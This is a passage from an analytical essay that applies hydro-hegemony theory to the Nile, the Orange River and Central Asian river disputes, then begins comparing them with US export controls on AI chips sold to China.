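The grain trade also shows that a corporate position can attract a challenger with a state behind it. Warner, Martin Keulertz and Sojamo, in a 2015 essay for ILEIA, a sustainable-farming organisation, describe how COFCO bought the food business of the trader Noble Group in 2014 to build a Chinese counterpart to Cargill. About a decade later, ETC Group ranked COFCO among the five dominant firms. China built a second position alongside the Western companies' without breaking theirs up, an option no state on a river has.

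So a company can set the terms on which others use a shared resource, which is enough to meet the definition of a hegemon. It rarely does so without a government's backing, and a government can usually overrule it. It makes sense to think of control over compute in layers. A developer may be the hegemon over its customers while its own government is the hegemon over the developer, and neither controls the factories in Taiwan.

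### What carries over

The framework needs a smaller unit of analysis than the river basin. Different parties hold vetoes over compute, so it is hard to identify a hegemon of the whole, but one can say who sets the terms at a particular chokepoint for a particular group of users. The four pillars still describe each side's sources of power, provided that position means how long the other side would need to find or build a substitute. Resource capture corresponds to buying up scarce capacity, containment to writing one-sided contracts or licences, and integration to offering access on attractive terms.

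The framework's account of resistance may work better for compute than for rivers. Its weakness is that an analyst can read almost any behaviour as hidden consent or hidden revolt. Chip factories and large data centres are expensive and hard to hide, so there should be better evidence of whether a party that has accepted the hegemon's terms is also preparing an alternative. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* defines digital sovereignty as the ability to change suppliers, keep essential services running through a disruption and negotiate access on acceptable terms. This definition offers a practical test of the party's progress, since a country or company that can do these things has a usable fallback even if it still buys most of its compute from the hegemon.

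## Egypt and Ethiopia on the Nile

The Nile is the best-documented case of a hegemon losing control of a river. For most of the twentieth century Egypt, the last country the Nile reaches, largely decided what upstream countries could build. Egypt objected to the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam for fourteen years, but Ethiopia inaugurated it in September 2025. The dam is Africa's largest hydroelectric project and sits on the Blue Nile, the river's main tributary.

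Eleven countries share the Nile basin, but about 85% of the river's water comes from Ethiopia (Cascão, 2026). Egypt gets 98% of its fresh water from the Nile, according to *Ethiopia's New Blue Nile Dams Rattle Egypt* (Ncube, 2026). Egypt therefore depends most on the river, yet it has the worst position because it is furthest downstream.

### Two treaties that left Ethiopia out

Britain negotiated the first agreement with Egypt in 1929, on behalf of Sudan and its own East African colonies. The agreement allotted 48 billion cubic metres of water a year to Egypt and 4 billion to Sudan. It also let Egypt veto any upstream project it considered a threat to its interests, build its own projects without asking anyone, and monitor the river's flow in upstream countries. Ethiopia was independent and did not sign, so the veto never legally bound it.

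In 1959 Egypt and Sudan, by then independent, agreed on new shares. allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026) gives them as 55.5 billion cubic metres a year for Egypt and 18.5 billion for Sudan. The negotiators set aside another 10 billion for evaporation from the reservoir Egypt was about to build at Aswan. The total of 84 billion was their estimate of the river's entire average flow. The agreement gave no share to Ethiopia or any other upstream country.

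Sudan's share of the water more than quadrupled under the deal, and Zeitoun and Warner allow that it may have signed because it considered the benefits sufficient. Egypt gained a partner with a stake in the treaty and was free to build the Aswan High Dam, which Zeitoun and Warner class as resource capture. In the theory's terms, Egypt won over one neighbour with benefits and contained the rest by leaving them out. Ethiopia has long rejected the 1959 agreement, arguing that two countries cannot settle what others are entitled to without consulting them.

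### How a downstream state kept control

Egypt could not hold back anyone's water, so its control depended on the other three pillars. Much of its material power came from allies. Zeitoun and Warner point out that Egypt and Israel had been the two largest recipients of American financial and political support. Egypt had also gone outside the Western donor system when it needed to, using Soviet money in the 1960s. Ethiopia had no comparable backer for a dam. According to Dialogue Earth's *China shifts power balance in the Nile river basin*, it was inconceivable that international lenders would fund a large upstream project without Egypt's explicit permission. Tony Allan remarked in 2005 that "the World Bank may need Egypt more than Egypt needs the World Bank".

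But Egypt's influence over lenders is easy to overstate. LSE's *Everywhere and nowhere to be seen* (2021) notes that the World Bank stopped funding major hydroelectric projects across the developing world in the 1980s and 1990s, when large dams had a reputation for cost overruns, displaced communities and environmental damage. For part of this period, Ethiopia would probably have struggled to borrow for a large dam even if Egypt had not objected.

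Egypt also threatened Ethiopia in the 1970s, when Ethiopia tried to start projects on the Blue Nile without consulting the other states. Pambazuka News' *Egypt and controlling the Nile* treats the episode as evidence that Egypt was prepared to go to war. Zeitoun and Warner suggest that the Nile was also one of Egypt's motives for covertly supporting the Eritrean Liberation Front, which was fighting for independence from Ethiopia, and Somali claims to Ethiopian territory. They quote the political scientist John Waterbury, who wrote in 2002 that Egypt could not dictate terms, but that no other state on the river would seek a confrontation with it.

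The doctrine of historic rights gave Egypt both bargaining power and ideational power. It holds that a country is entitled to keep using as much water as it has long used. If a negotiator accepts this, any new upstream use looks like taking something from Egypt, and the talks never reach how to divide the river from scratch. Inside Egypt the Nile is also a matter of national survival, which makes compromise politically dangerous. In October 2026 the prime minister, Mostafa Madbouly, still called the river a matter of "national security and existential importance" (The National, *Egypt committed to diplomatic solution on Nile dam dispute with Ethiopia*, 2026).

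Ethiopian governments never seem to have believed in Egypt's historic rights to the Nile. Egypt's ideas influenced its own public and donors much more than Ethiopia, the country it most needed to persuade. If hegemony requires the weaker party to see the arrangement as right, as Robert Cox held, then Egypt may never have had it over Ethiopia. Egypt was dominant, and Ethiopia was too poor and too divided to object effectively.

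### Consent that hid a contest

Between 1956 and 1964, the US Bureau of Reclamation surveyed the Blue Nile and identified a possible site for what became the Renaissance Dam. The online magazine Geeska attributes the decades-long delay in building it to internal conflict, weak political will, limited capacity and diplomatic support, and pressure from Egypt. Meanwhile, Ethiopian farmers built very small dams, some of them on tributaries of the Nile. Zeitoun and Warner mention these dams as a way of coping, much like the rainwater tanks on Palestinian roofs.

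In 1999 the Nile states set up the Nile Basin Initiative, a forum for planning joint projects with help from the World Bank and other donors. By joining, Ethiopia appeared to accept Egypt's continued dominance, and Zeitoun and Warner worried in 2006 that official enthusiasm for cooperation was drowning out Ethiopian critics. Egypt supported the Initiative's projects while continuing its own irrigation schemes in the desert.

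Cascão interpreted Ethiopia's behaviour differently. In a 2008 article that Zeitoun and colleagues quote, she wrote that Ethiopia had "signalled apparent consent, which has in practice been veiled contest". Her *Changing Power Relations in the Nile River Basin* (2009) examined how political and economic changes in Sudan and the upstream countries over the previous decade might affect the balance of power and the cooperation process. Both articles appeared before anyone outside Ethiopia's government had heard of the Renaissance Dam. Zeitoun and colleagues say that the shift in power between Egypt and Ethiopia was still largely undetected in 2010.

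Membership of the Initiative gave Ethiopia a coalition it could not have built by itself. The Nile states had been negotiating the Cooperative Framework Agreement, a treaty to replace the older agreements, but got stuck on one clause. The upstream states were willing to promise not to significantly affect another country's water security. Egypt and Sudan wanted the clause to protect their current uses and rights too, which would in effect have written the 1959 shares into the new treaty. In May 2010 Ethiopia and several of the countries around Lake Victoria signed the treaty without Egypt and Sudan.

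The agreement provides for a permanent Nile Basin Commission and is based on the principle of equitable and reasonable use. Zeitoun and colleagues suggest that Ethiopia's signature may have challenged Egypt more deeply than the dam did, because the treaty would change who makes the rules. In their framework, signing it was counter-hegemony, whereas requesting a few billion cubic metres under the 1959 agreement would have been resistance.

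The treaty entered into force in October 2024, after South Sudan became the sixth and last country needed to ratify it. Collecting the required ratifications had taken fourteen years. The treaty has limited practical effect on Egypt, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. Egypt can now object that it never joined this agreement, as Ethiopia does about the one from 1959.

Ethiopia's officials may have joined the Initiative to undermine Egypt's position, or they may have joined in good faith and changed course when they saw a better option. The term "veiled contest" describes the effect of Ethiopia's behaviour fairly well, but it is still unknown whether the officials planned that effect.

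### Paying for the dam at home

Egypt's influence over lenders was useful only while Ethiopia needed to borrow from them, so Ethiopia paid for the dam without them. The dam's estimated cost was about US$4.7 billion, or some 7% of gross national product, a huge sum for a poor country. The government raised money by selling bonds to the public. It turned down Egypt's offer of finance because it wanted to own the whole dam.

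In 2006 Zeitoun and Warner described Ethiopia as far more likely than Egypt to be held back by a lack of funds. Five years later Ethiopia was paying for a huge dam itself, as Turkey had done for GAP. Domestic finance also changed Ethiopia's internal politics, because citizens who had bought bonds had a stake in the dam, and the government could not easily trade away in negotiations a project it had asked them to pay for.

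Ethiopia paid for the Renaissance Dam domestically, and China's money went mainly into associated equipment such as power lines. China's part is therefore less clear than some accounts suggest. Dialogue Earth attributes a wider shift in power on the Nile to Chinese-funded dams, and LSE cites the scholar Harry Verhoeven, who calls China the "game changer" for Africa's energy infrastructure because it offered an alternative source of funds. Chinese funding still mattered to the Renaissance Dam, since a dam earns nothing if it cannot deliver its electricity. Ethiopia escaped Egypt's veto by combining its own savings with money from a lender that Egypt could not easily influence, and the project would probably have been much harder with only one of them.

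### From the first stone to the stand-off of 2026

Ethiopia began building the dam in April 2011, two months after protests forced Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, from office. The announcement of the project took Egypt by surprise. The finished dam can generate about 5,150 megawatts, and its reservoir can hold about 74 billion cubic metres of water, by coincidence the same volume that Egypt and Sudan divided between them in 1959.

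A hydroelectric dam uses up little water. It delays the flow while the reservoir fills, but afterward the water continues downstream through the turbines, apart from what evaporates. Cascão does not expect the dam to greatly affect how much water Egypt and Sudan receive. The practical dispute is mostly about dry years. In a long drought, Ethiopia has to choose between holding water back to generate power later and releasing it to farmers downstream, and Egypt wants a binding agreement on that choice. The Aswan reservoir can store more than two years of Egypt's allotment, but several dry years in a row could exhaust it.

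Cascão considers the dam's political effects more important than its effects on the river. For the first time, Ethiopia had built a large dam on the Nile without downstream approval, which she regards as the end of Egypt's monopoly. The dam also forced Egypt into negotiations it had previously been able to avoid. In March 2015, Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed a declaration of principles for the project but left the operating rules for later.

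The first Trump administration tried to settle these rules before Ethiopia began to fill the reservoir. According to Cascão, it offered debt relief and support to the new governments in Ethiopia and Sudan, and more financial and military aid to Egypt. In exchange, it wanted support for the Abraham Accords, agreements to normalise relations with Israel. The talks produced no final agreement. Ethiopia began filling the reservoir in the summer of 2020, raised the level again in the rainy seasons that followed, and generated its first electricity in February 2022.

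Each filling of the reservoir also made an attack less likely. Early in construction, a strike would have destroyed an empty structure. Once the reservoir was full, breaking the dam could send an enormous flood into Sudan, Egypt's closest partner on the river. The newsletter Sahan (2026) gives this as the reason Egypt is unlikely to try to seriously damage the dam. Egypt's threats were therefore most credible early in construction, when its government was least stable.

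Relations deteriorated further in 2026. According to Al-Monitor's *How Ethiopia's new dams test Egypt's ability* (2026), Ethiopia announced plans for three more dams on the Blue Nile, upstream of the existing one, and its water minister was still promoting them in August. *Egypt seeks greater share of Nile water amid rising tension with Ethiopia* (Tabikha, 2026) reports that by the end of September Egypt was seeking a greater share of the river and denying Ethiopian accusations that it was backing rebels in the northern region of Tigray. A few days later Madbouly said Egypt remained committed to a diplomatic solution.

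On 2 November the foreign and irrigation ministers of Egypt and Sudan met in Cairo and issued a joint statement, according to an article from the Ethiopian outlet Addis Standard carried by allAfrica. The ministers called their countries' water security "indivisible" and urged Ethiopia to give up "unilateral policies" and return to negotiations. Ethiopia says it has a sovereign right to develop the river and favours equitable use by everyone. Fifteen years after construction began, the two sides still have no binding agreement on how to run the dam.

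### Provocation or opportunity

If Egypt's domination provoked Ethiopia, a hegemon can protect itself by treating others better, but if Ethiopia simply grew strong enough to act, better treatment might have made little difference.

Opportunity explains the timing of Ethiopia's challenge better than resentment of the 1959 agreement does, since the agreement excluded Ethiopia just as completely in 1965 as in 2010. By then, Ethiopia was emerging from decades of civil war and famine, its economy was growing quickly, and China was willing to build infrastructure that Western lenders would not finance. Dialogue Earth notes that Egypt's dominance was already unpopular in the basin, but that chronic crises at home kept the upstream countries from doing much about it.

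Ethiopia was already preparing to build the dam before the revolution in Cairo. Its engineers resurveyed the site in 2009 and 2010, and the upstream states signed the Cooperative Framework Agreement nine months before Mubarak fell. The revolution probably made it easier for Ethiopia to announce the project and harder for Egypt to respond.

Domination does help to explain the form the challenge took. Most Ethiopians had no electricity in 2011, so any Ethiopian government would have wanted a large dam, even if the rules for sharing the river had been generous. But it would not necessarily have wanted to build one alone, in secret and at such expense. Ethiopia refused Egyptian money, which suggests that by this point it valued control over the dam more than the savings from sharing it. The support for the new treaty from the countries around Lake Victoria is further evidence. They contribute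 much less water than Ethiopia and had no stake in its dam, but they signed the treaty, and they too had been left out of the 1959 division.

The likeliest explanation is that growth and outside finance determined when Ethiopia acted, while decades of exclusion made it act without Egypt. Other rivers support the first half of this. Iraq and Syria faced a dominant Turkey and had plenty of grievances, but war and instability left them too weak to do anything about its dams. Testing the second half would require a case in which Egypt had offered Ethiopia a real share early on, and it never did. (South Africa and some others did share the benefits of their rivers.)

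Both theories of order explain part of this history. Egypt kept the peace for about half a century without Ethiopia's consent, which fits hegemonic stability theory. Ethiopia seems to have been looking for alternatives from at least the late 1990s, which fits the Gramscian account. We would miss this preparation if we looked only at Egypt's strength, but Ethiopia's resentment alone would have led us to expect the dam several decades earlier.

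### Egypt as the challenger

İlkbahar and Mercan argue that the roles have since partly reversed, and that Egypt has turned to counter-hegemonic tactics. Its recent behaviour fits the tactics that Zeitoun and colleagues listed for weaker states. Egypt has allied with Sudan, pressed for the United Nations to get involved, and appealed to international law, including the duties to avoid significant harm and to notify and consult other states before building. These are all leverage mechanisms, whereas in the 1970s Egypt answered Ethiopian plans with a warning.

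"Counter-hegemonic" is a slightly odd word for Egypt's aims, however, because Egypt is mainly trying to restore old terms. In the November statement, Egypt insisted that the dispute should involve only Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia, and rejected a role for the other Nile countries. It offered to support development projects in the southern part of the basin if the countries there notify and consult first. Egypt is still trying to control the agenda and decide who takes part, as it did in 1959, so it is acting like a hegemon toward the other upstream countries even while it acts like a weaker party toward Ethiopia.

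Ethiopia has not clearly become the new hegemon either. It decides how to run its own dam, but Egypt still uses more of the Nile's water than any other country, and Ethiopia has not persuaded Egypt to accept the dam as legitimate. In the 2006 framework's terms, control of the river has gone from consolidated to contested, which is more dangerous.

A state that successfully challenges a hegemon will not necessarily be fairer. Tawfik (2015), an early study of the dam as a counter-hegemonic tool, questioned whether Ethiopia's challenge would lead to the river's benefits being shared more equitably. The evidence since then is mixed. Ethiopia says the dam can reduce seasonal flooding and supply electricity to its neighbours, which would be real benefits. But Ethiopia refuses to manage the dam jointly and is planning three more over Egypt's objections, which Egypt could reasonably call resource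 capture.

### What the quiet years meant

In 2006 Zeitoun and Warner used the calm on the Nile as evidence against Frederick Frey's prediction about strong downstream states. Within five years, upstream states had signed a rival treaty and Ethiopia had started building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam.

They made this mistake even though they had warned that the absence of war does not mean the absence of conflict. Ethiopia was fighting civil wars, could not borrow, and had reason to fear Egypt, so the calm on the Nile had little to do with whether it accepted the 1959 division. Any one of these constraints would have kept Ethiopia as quiet as real consent would. An observer who recorded only treaties, threats and official statements for several decades would still have learned very little about what Ethiopia would do once it had the money.

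The better clues in 2008 were Ethiopia's growing economy, its new sources of finance and its work with other upstream states inside an organisation that Egypt supported. Cascão noticed some of these and drew the right conclusion. Her conclusion is stronger evidence than an explanation after the event, but it is one case, and nobody seems to have counted how often scholars have suspected a veiled contest on a river where no open challenge followed.

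## Two dominant states that came to share benefits

Unlike Egypt on the Nile, South Africa and Uzbekistan eventually offered their upstream neighbours a share of the benefits. Both were far stronger than those neighbours and had first put heavy pressure on them. Researchers have studied few other cases of this kind.

### Lesotho before the treaty

South Africa surrounds Lesotho, a small mountain country where the Orange River rises. Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, is the center of South Africa's economy but has too little water of its own. Lesotho therefore has an advantage as the upstream country, but all its overland trade has to cross South Africa.

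In January 1986 South Africa blockaded Lesotho, demanding that it expel members of the African National Congress, the banned movement fighting apartheid. Within three weeks Lesotho's army overthrew the prime minister, Leabua Jonathan. The new military government signed a water treaty with South Africa that October. The two countries had discussed the water project for decades. Historians disagree about whether water was also a motive for the blockade. Either way, Lesotho agreed the final terms with a neighbour that had just shown it could cut off Lesotho's supplies. According to *Time to Rethink Water Deal, Says Lesotho* (Orderson, 2026), the two governments did not consult the public.

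The workshop paper *Hydro Hegemony in the Context of the Orange River Basin* (2005) attributes South Africa's hegemony to its military power and its desire to capture water. But South Africa could not build dams in Lesotho's mountains by force. It needed a government there that would provide the land and keep the works running for decades, and it was willing to pay for that.

### How the treaty divides the savings

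The Lesotho Highlands Water Project stores water behind dams in the highlands and carries it north to South Africa through tunnels by gravity. Under the agreement, reproduced in FAO's *Treaty on the Lesotho highlands water project*, South Africa pays the full cost of delivering the water, while Lesotho pays for the hydroelectric part and keeps the electricity. AquaPedia's *Treaty on the Lesotho Highlands Water Project* attributes this split partly to an international aid boycott of apartheid South Africa, which forced the two countries to finance the project in sections.

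South Africa also pays Lesotho a royalty. To set it, planners compared the cost of the highlands project, H, with the cost of South Africa's best alternative, P, which was to pump the same amount of water from further down the Orange River. Lesotho receives 56% of the saving, P − H, and South Africa keeps 44%. If pumping cost 100 and the highlands project cost 60, Lesotho would receive 22.4 and South Africa would pay 82.4 in total, which is still 17.6 less than its alternative. The treaty put Lesotho's share at about 1.3 billion maloti in 1985 prices and South Africa's at about 1 billion rand. (Lesotho's currency, the loti, has the same value as the rand.)

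Both sides gain under this formula whenever the highlands project is cheaper than South Africa's alternative. But Lesotho's income depends mainly on how much that alternative would cost. If it had been cheap, Lesotho would have earned very little, however badly Gauteng needed the water. The treaty also counts the extra customs revenue Lesotho gets from the project as an advance on its royalties, so the cash payments come to less than the headline 56%.

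Lesotho receives the royalty in two parts. A fixed monthly payment covers savings on construction and runs for fifty years from January 1995. Variable payments cover savings on pumping and maintenance, and depend on how much water Lesotho delivers. After 2044, only the variable payments continue.

South Africa now receives about 780 million cubic metres of water a year, which the Lesotho newspaper Newsday puts at about 60% of Gauteng's needs. That volume is about a third of what is eventually planned under the treaty. A second phase, due for completion in 2028 or 2029, would raise the maximum to 1,270 million. Sunday Express, another Lesotho newspaper, quotes an official as saying royalties are about 350 million maloti a month, or a little over five maloti per cubic metre. Royalties are the government's third-largest source of revenue, after taxes and its share of regional customs duties.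 Lesotho also gets electricity from a 72-megawatt plant at 'Muela, which is useful to a small country but produces a tiny fraction of the output of Ethiopia's dam.

### Who can turn off the water

An upstream country can normally threaten to withhold water. The treaty takes this option away from Lesotho by banning unilateral interference with deliveries "for any reason whatsoever" and requiring engineers to design the tunnels so that, as far as possible, neither country can interfere alone. These rules apply equally to both countries, but they constrain Lesotho much more because South Africa had no reason to block its own water supply. The treaty also did nothing to stop South Africa from closing the border again.

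Lesotho got some control in return. Each country appoints three members to a joint commission, which can act only if both delegations agree. Every phase after the first also needs the consent of both governments, but a government that refuses must compensate the other for money already spent on preparations. The treaty therefore combines shared benefits (integration) with a fair amount of containment.

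South Africa still used force after apartheid ended. In September 1998, during political unrest in Lesotho, it sent in troops, who killed soldiers guarding Katse Dam, the project's main reservoir.

### Benign leader or water grabber

Turton and Funke (2008), in *Hydro-hegemony in the context of the Orange River Basin*, call South Africa a "plus-sum hegemon", meaning roughly one whose leadership leaves everyone better off. According to Warner and colleagues, the geographer Kathryn Furlong argued instead that South Africa was promoting a harmful neoliberalism. Sebastian and Warner would not go as far as Furlong, but they suggested that South Africa may be engaged in "water grabbing", in which a powerful party takes control of water at others' expense.

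The disagreement is partly about whose interests to count. If we compare how the two governments fare with and without the deal, Turton and Funke have a good case, because Lesotho earns a large income from water it could hardly have sold to anyone else. The charge of grabbing is hard to reconcile with a formula that gives Lesotho more than half of the savings. The charge better fits the events of 1986, when Lesotho's government came to power during a blockade and signed the deal within the year.

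Zeitoun and Warner treat the Orange River as a case of integration because South Africa negotiates benefits with Botswana, Lesotho and Namibia through the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc. But they also report that at least one Namibian water professional complained of coercive tactics through the same bloc. This complaint is thin evidence, but Namibia has an obvious grievance, since it is furthest downstream and was still under South African rule when South Africa and Lesotho agreed to divert water upstream of it.

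Zeitoun and Warner also mention that South Africa's negotiations with Zimbabwe and Mozambique over the Limpopo and Incomati rivers were less successful. A state can apparently lead on one river and fail to on another, which is a reason to be careful about calling any state a benign hegemon in general.

### Lesotho asks for better terms

Lesotho's consent to the second phase is much more convincing than its doubtful consent to the original treaty. The two countries reviewed the treaty between 2008 and 2010 and signed an agreement on the second phase in August 2011, according to a South African parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. By then both had elected governments, and Lesotho could have refused. The Lesotho Highlands Development Authority, which runs Lesotho's side of the project, says in *The Beginnings* that the treaty has never needed major adjustment and that neither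 country has used its arbitration procedure.

Lesotho wants more despite the calm. Its natural resources minister, Mohlomi Moleko, wants to revisit the royalties and compensation, and Orderson reports that talks were due to start in April 2026. A month earlier, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, had complained that Lesotho was selling "something free that just falls on their mountains". Mokhethi (2026) reports in *Lesotho seeks compensation and economic support from South Africa* that Lesotho's foreign minister asked South Africa in June for compensation for historical injustices, including apartheid-era raids and the loss of land.

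In the theory's terms this is resistance, because Lesotho is asking for a better price within the existing arrangement rather than building an alternative. An alternative would be hard to build, since water for any other customer would have to cross South Africa. Lesotho has also come to depend on the income from the water. The World Bank's *Macro Poverty Outlook* (2026) notes that higher water royalties partly offset a sharp fall in Lesotho's customs revenue in 2025.

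People living near the dams have a stronger complaint than the government does. The treaty promises them a standard of living "not inferior" to what they had before, and it counts the measures needed to achieve this as a project cost. Yet *Lesotho dam project misses deadline to pay multi-million compensation claim* (Mokhethi, 2026) reports that dozens of communities below Katse Dam have been waiting for compensation since 2013. Courts have since ordered the dam authority to pay 90 million maloti (Bizcommunity, *Lesotho dam authority must pay M90m in long-overdue compensation*). After investigating the effects of the new Polihali Dam, Lesotho's Ombudsman called for a full review of the treaty because it does too little for displaced people, according to Newsday.

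Nobody outside the authority has been able to check whether these families ended up better or worse off. The Seinoli Trust, which represents them, went to court for the necessary data. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge told the two sides to negotiate. Bizcommunity's *Court orders Lesotho dams’ authority to release data on affected communities* reports that the High Court later ordered the authority to release the data. Lesotho shares the blame with South Africa, because its government receives the royalties and the authority is a Lesotho public body. A hegemon can therefore share benefits with a neighbouring state without most of them reaching the people who gave up their land.

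### Uzbekistan's campaign against its neighbours' dams

The Amu Darya and the Syr Darya flow from the mountains of Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan to the farmland of Uzbekistan. The upstream countries want to release water in winter, when they most need electricity, but Uzbekistan wants it between April and September to irrigate cotton and other crops. Soviet planners had given most of the benefit to the farms, and in 1992 the newly independent states agreed to keep the Soviet division. Kyrgyzstan, where the Syr Darya's source rivers begin, was left with about 0.5% of the river's water.

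Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan each planned a very large dam, Rogun and Kambar-Ata 1, which would give them control over when the water flowed. Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, regarded both as a threat to his country's existence. Menga identifies five tactics that Uzbekistan used to block them and protect its position between 1991 and 2013:

- **International support.** Uzbek leaders repeatedly criticised the dams at the UN General Assembly and other forums.
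- **Knowledge construction.** The government promoted research warning that an earthquake could break a dam and cause a catastrophe.
- **International law.** Uzbekistan ratified two water conventions in 2007 and then insisted that its neighbours notify and consult it before building.
- **Active stalling.** From 2010 it delayed thousands of rail wagons bound for the Rogun site, and in 2012 it dismantled one of Tajikistan's three main rail links.
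- **Resource capture.** It built reservoirs to catch the water that Kyrgyzstan releases in winter, without notifying or consulting Kyrgyzstan.

Scholars usually associate several of these tactics with weaker states. Uzbekistan was downstream and could not physically stop its neighbours from building, so it used its control of Tajikistan's rail routes and frequently cut off the natural gas it supplied to both countries. Using strength in one area to gain leverage in another is called issue linkage, and it works at least as well for a hegemon as for its opponents.

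Menga concludes that ideas seem to matter most in keeping a hegemon in place, but his own case better supports the importance of material power. The Tajik and Kyrgyz governments never accepted Uzbekistan's arguments against the dams, but they could not build with materials stuck at the border. The arguments may have worked better on foreign governments and lenders deciding whether to fund the dams.

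### The turn after 2016

Karimov died in September 2016. A year later his successor, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, announced that Uzbekistan would help build Kambar-Ata 1. *Hydro-hegemony and transboundary conflict resolution* (Ataev, 2023) describes the agreements that followed. In October 2017 Uzbekistan recognised Kyrgyzstan's ownership of the disputed Kasan-Sai reservoir, which Uzbek troops had been guarding. Uzbekistan still uses 90% of the water but now pays most of the upkeep. It agreed in 2021 to build two hydroelectric plants with Tajikistan on the Zarafshon River, and in 2022 it committed to buying electricity from Rogun. In January 2023 it signed a plan with Kyrgyzstan to finance Kambar-Ata 1, which should generate about 1,900 megawatts.

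Ataev thinks two changes in Uzbekistan's circumstances explain the shift more than the change in leader does. Mirziyoyev had been Karimov's prime minister since 2003 and had spent years writing hostile letters to his Tajik counterpart about Rogun. But Uzbekistan was running short of gas and electricity, and in January 2023 it decided to import Russian gas for the first time since independence. It had also lost its hold over Kyrgyzstan's gas supply. Because Uzbekistan had so often cut off its gas to put pressure on it, Kyrgyzstan sold its gas network to the Russian company Gazprom in 2013 for one dollar, in exchange for investment, and Russia gradually replaced Uzbekistan as its main supplier.

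This explains why the new policy lasted, but it explains less well why the policy began when it did. Kyrgyzstan sold the network three years before Karimov died, and during those years Uzbekistan did not soften its policy at all. Uzbekistan's worst energy crisis came in the winter of 2022–23, well after the policy changed. The gas deal also cannot explain why Uzbekistan became friendlier to Tajikistan at the same time. Most likely, the shortages and lost leverage had made the old policy no longer worth keeping, and it took a new president to abandon it.

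Relations have continued to improve since Ataev wrote. The World Bank approved a $350 million grant for Rogun in December 2024, and in March 2025 the presidents of Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan signed a treaty fixing the point where their three borders meet. As of 2026, neither large dam is complete.

### When a hegemon pays

What each state needed from its upstream neighbours explains why South Africa and Uzbekistan came to share benefits and Egypt did not. Position does not explain it, since all three were downstream of the neighbours they dominated. Egypt already received nearly all the water it wanted and only needed Ethiopia to build nothing. It is often easy for a hegemon to stop a neighbour from building, through threats or by discouraging lenders. South Africa needed Lesotho to build dams and keep delivering water, and it is very hard to force a state to do that for fifty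 years. At first Uzbekistan wanted its neighbours to leave the rivers alone, and it obstructed them. Once it wanted their electricity, it offered to help pay for the dams.

Uzbekistan's response to Afghanistan is consistent with this rule, though three cases cannot prove it. In 2022 the Taliban government began digging the Qosh Tepa Canal to divert water from the Amu Darya. The canal offers Uzbekistan nothing, and by September 2023 Mirziyoyev was warning that it could "radically change the water regime" of Central Asia, much as Karimov used to warn about Rogun.

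Neither settlement gave the weaker side much more say over the river. Uzbekistan has kept the Soviet division of the water, with a few compromises, and Ataev argues that it has redefined its hegemony without giving it up. South Africa still pays according to a formula from 1986. In both cases the stronger state shared the gains from new construction, a much smaller concession than giving up water.

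Consent is also hard to judge in Central Asia, because governments there can suppress objections. In 2022 Kyrgyzstan agreed to transfer the land under the Andijan reservoir to Uzbekistan in exchange for land elsewhere. Its government pushed the deal through parliament without publishing the details, and more than 20 opponents went to jail on what Ataev calls dubious charges. They had argued that Kyrgyzstan was giving up water for its farmers and bargaining power over Uzbekistan. The two governments now get on well, but the deal faces little open opposition partly because its critics were jailed. A later Kyrgyz government could reopen it, much as Lesotho's elected leaders are now reopening a treaty that a military government signed.

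## US limits on AI chips for China, and China's answers

Egypt mainly wanted Ethiopia to build nothing on the Nile. Since October 2022 the United States has similarly tried to hold back China's AI industry by withholding advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issues the rules. China has protested against them, found ways around several, spent heavily on its own chips, and used its control over rare earth supplies to bargain for relief.

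### The first controls, and the allies

According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the controls of 7 October 2022 aimed to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. They covered the fastest AI chips, the tools for making advanced chips, and help from American engineers at advanced Chinese factories. Nvidia's two best accelerators, the A100 and H100, exceeded the limit, so the company designed the A800 and H800 for China to stay just below it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

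BIS closed this gap in October 2023. The trade-law note *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes new technical limits, a duty to notify the government about certain chips just below those limits, and an exemption for chips in consumer products. BIS also began to require a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company could no longer get around the limits by having chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

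The United States needed Dutch and Japanese controls as well as its own, since ASML is Dutch and several other toolmakers are Japanese. The Netherlands had kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, at American urging. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment, and the Netherlands for some of ASML's older machines. Both governments may well have shared American worries about China. But they also knew that the United States could try to regulate their companies directly under its foreign direct product rule, by which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

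In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened the US claim of authority over foreign-made goods and restricted high-bandwidth memory. The day after BIS announced the package, China banned gallium and germanium exports to American buyers.

### A worldwide system that never took effect

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips almost freely, most other countries would have faced a cap, and China and other embargoed countries would have stayed shut out. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes exceptions for small orders and for approved data-centre operators. Approved companies from the United States and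 certain allies could have built data centres in most of the world under a single authorisation, while those from other countries would have needed a separate authorisation for each country they built in.

Many middle-tier countries objected to their placement, as did the chip industry. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that amid these protests, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Formal repeal took another eighteen months. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied, so BIS issued guidance in May 2026. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they were.

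### Selling China the second-best chip

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to comply with the 2023 limits. The Trump administration began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, which in practice stopped sales, but reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

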